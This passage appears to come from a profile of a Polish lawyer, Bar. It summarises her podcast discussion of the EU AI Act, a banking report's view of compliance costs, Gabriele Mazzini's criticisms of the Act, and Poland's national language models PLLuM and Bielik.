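Bar also discussed the AI Act for a general audience in *The EU AI Act Uncovered*, episode 66 of the podcast *AI Snacks with Romy & Roby*. She talks to Anastassia Lauterbach for about 50 minutes. The episode's summary lists the topics but not her answers. The topics include her move from traditional law to technology, the use of AI in Polish companies, national language models, responsible AI and the cost of complying with the Act.

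The banking report is the better source for a position on cost that Bar has published under her name. Szostek, Bar and their colleagues expected the proposed rules to raise banks' operating costs considerably. They thought regulation could hold back innovation but also make the requirements clearer. Gabriele Mazzini, the Act's lead author, has criticisms of it that are awkward for its defenders. He discussed them with Spence in *The inside story of the EU's AI Act*, including places where he thinks the Act goes further than necessary.

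Poland has at least two national language models. Scientific institutions developed PLLuM with support from the Ministry of Digital Affairs, and the SpeakLeash Foundation developed Bielik, which an organisation can run on its own computers. That could suit a bank or law firm that doesn't want to send confidential documents to an outside company.

The part on responsible AI discusses transparency, accountability and bias, which the banking report had also covered. Later chapters cover audits, lawsuits and insurance. The longest, at nearly seven minutes, is about the opacity of deep learning and the case for cautious regulation, which is close to the subject of Bar's 2020 article.
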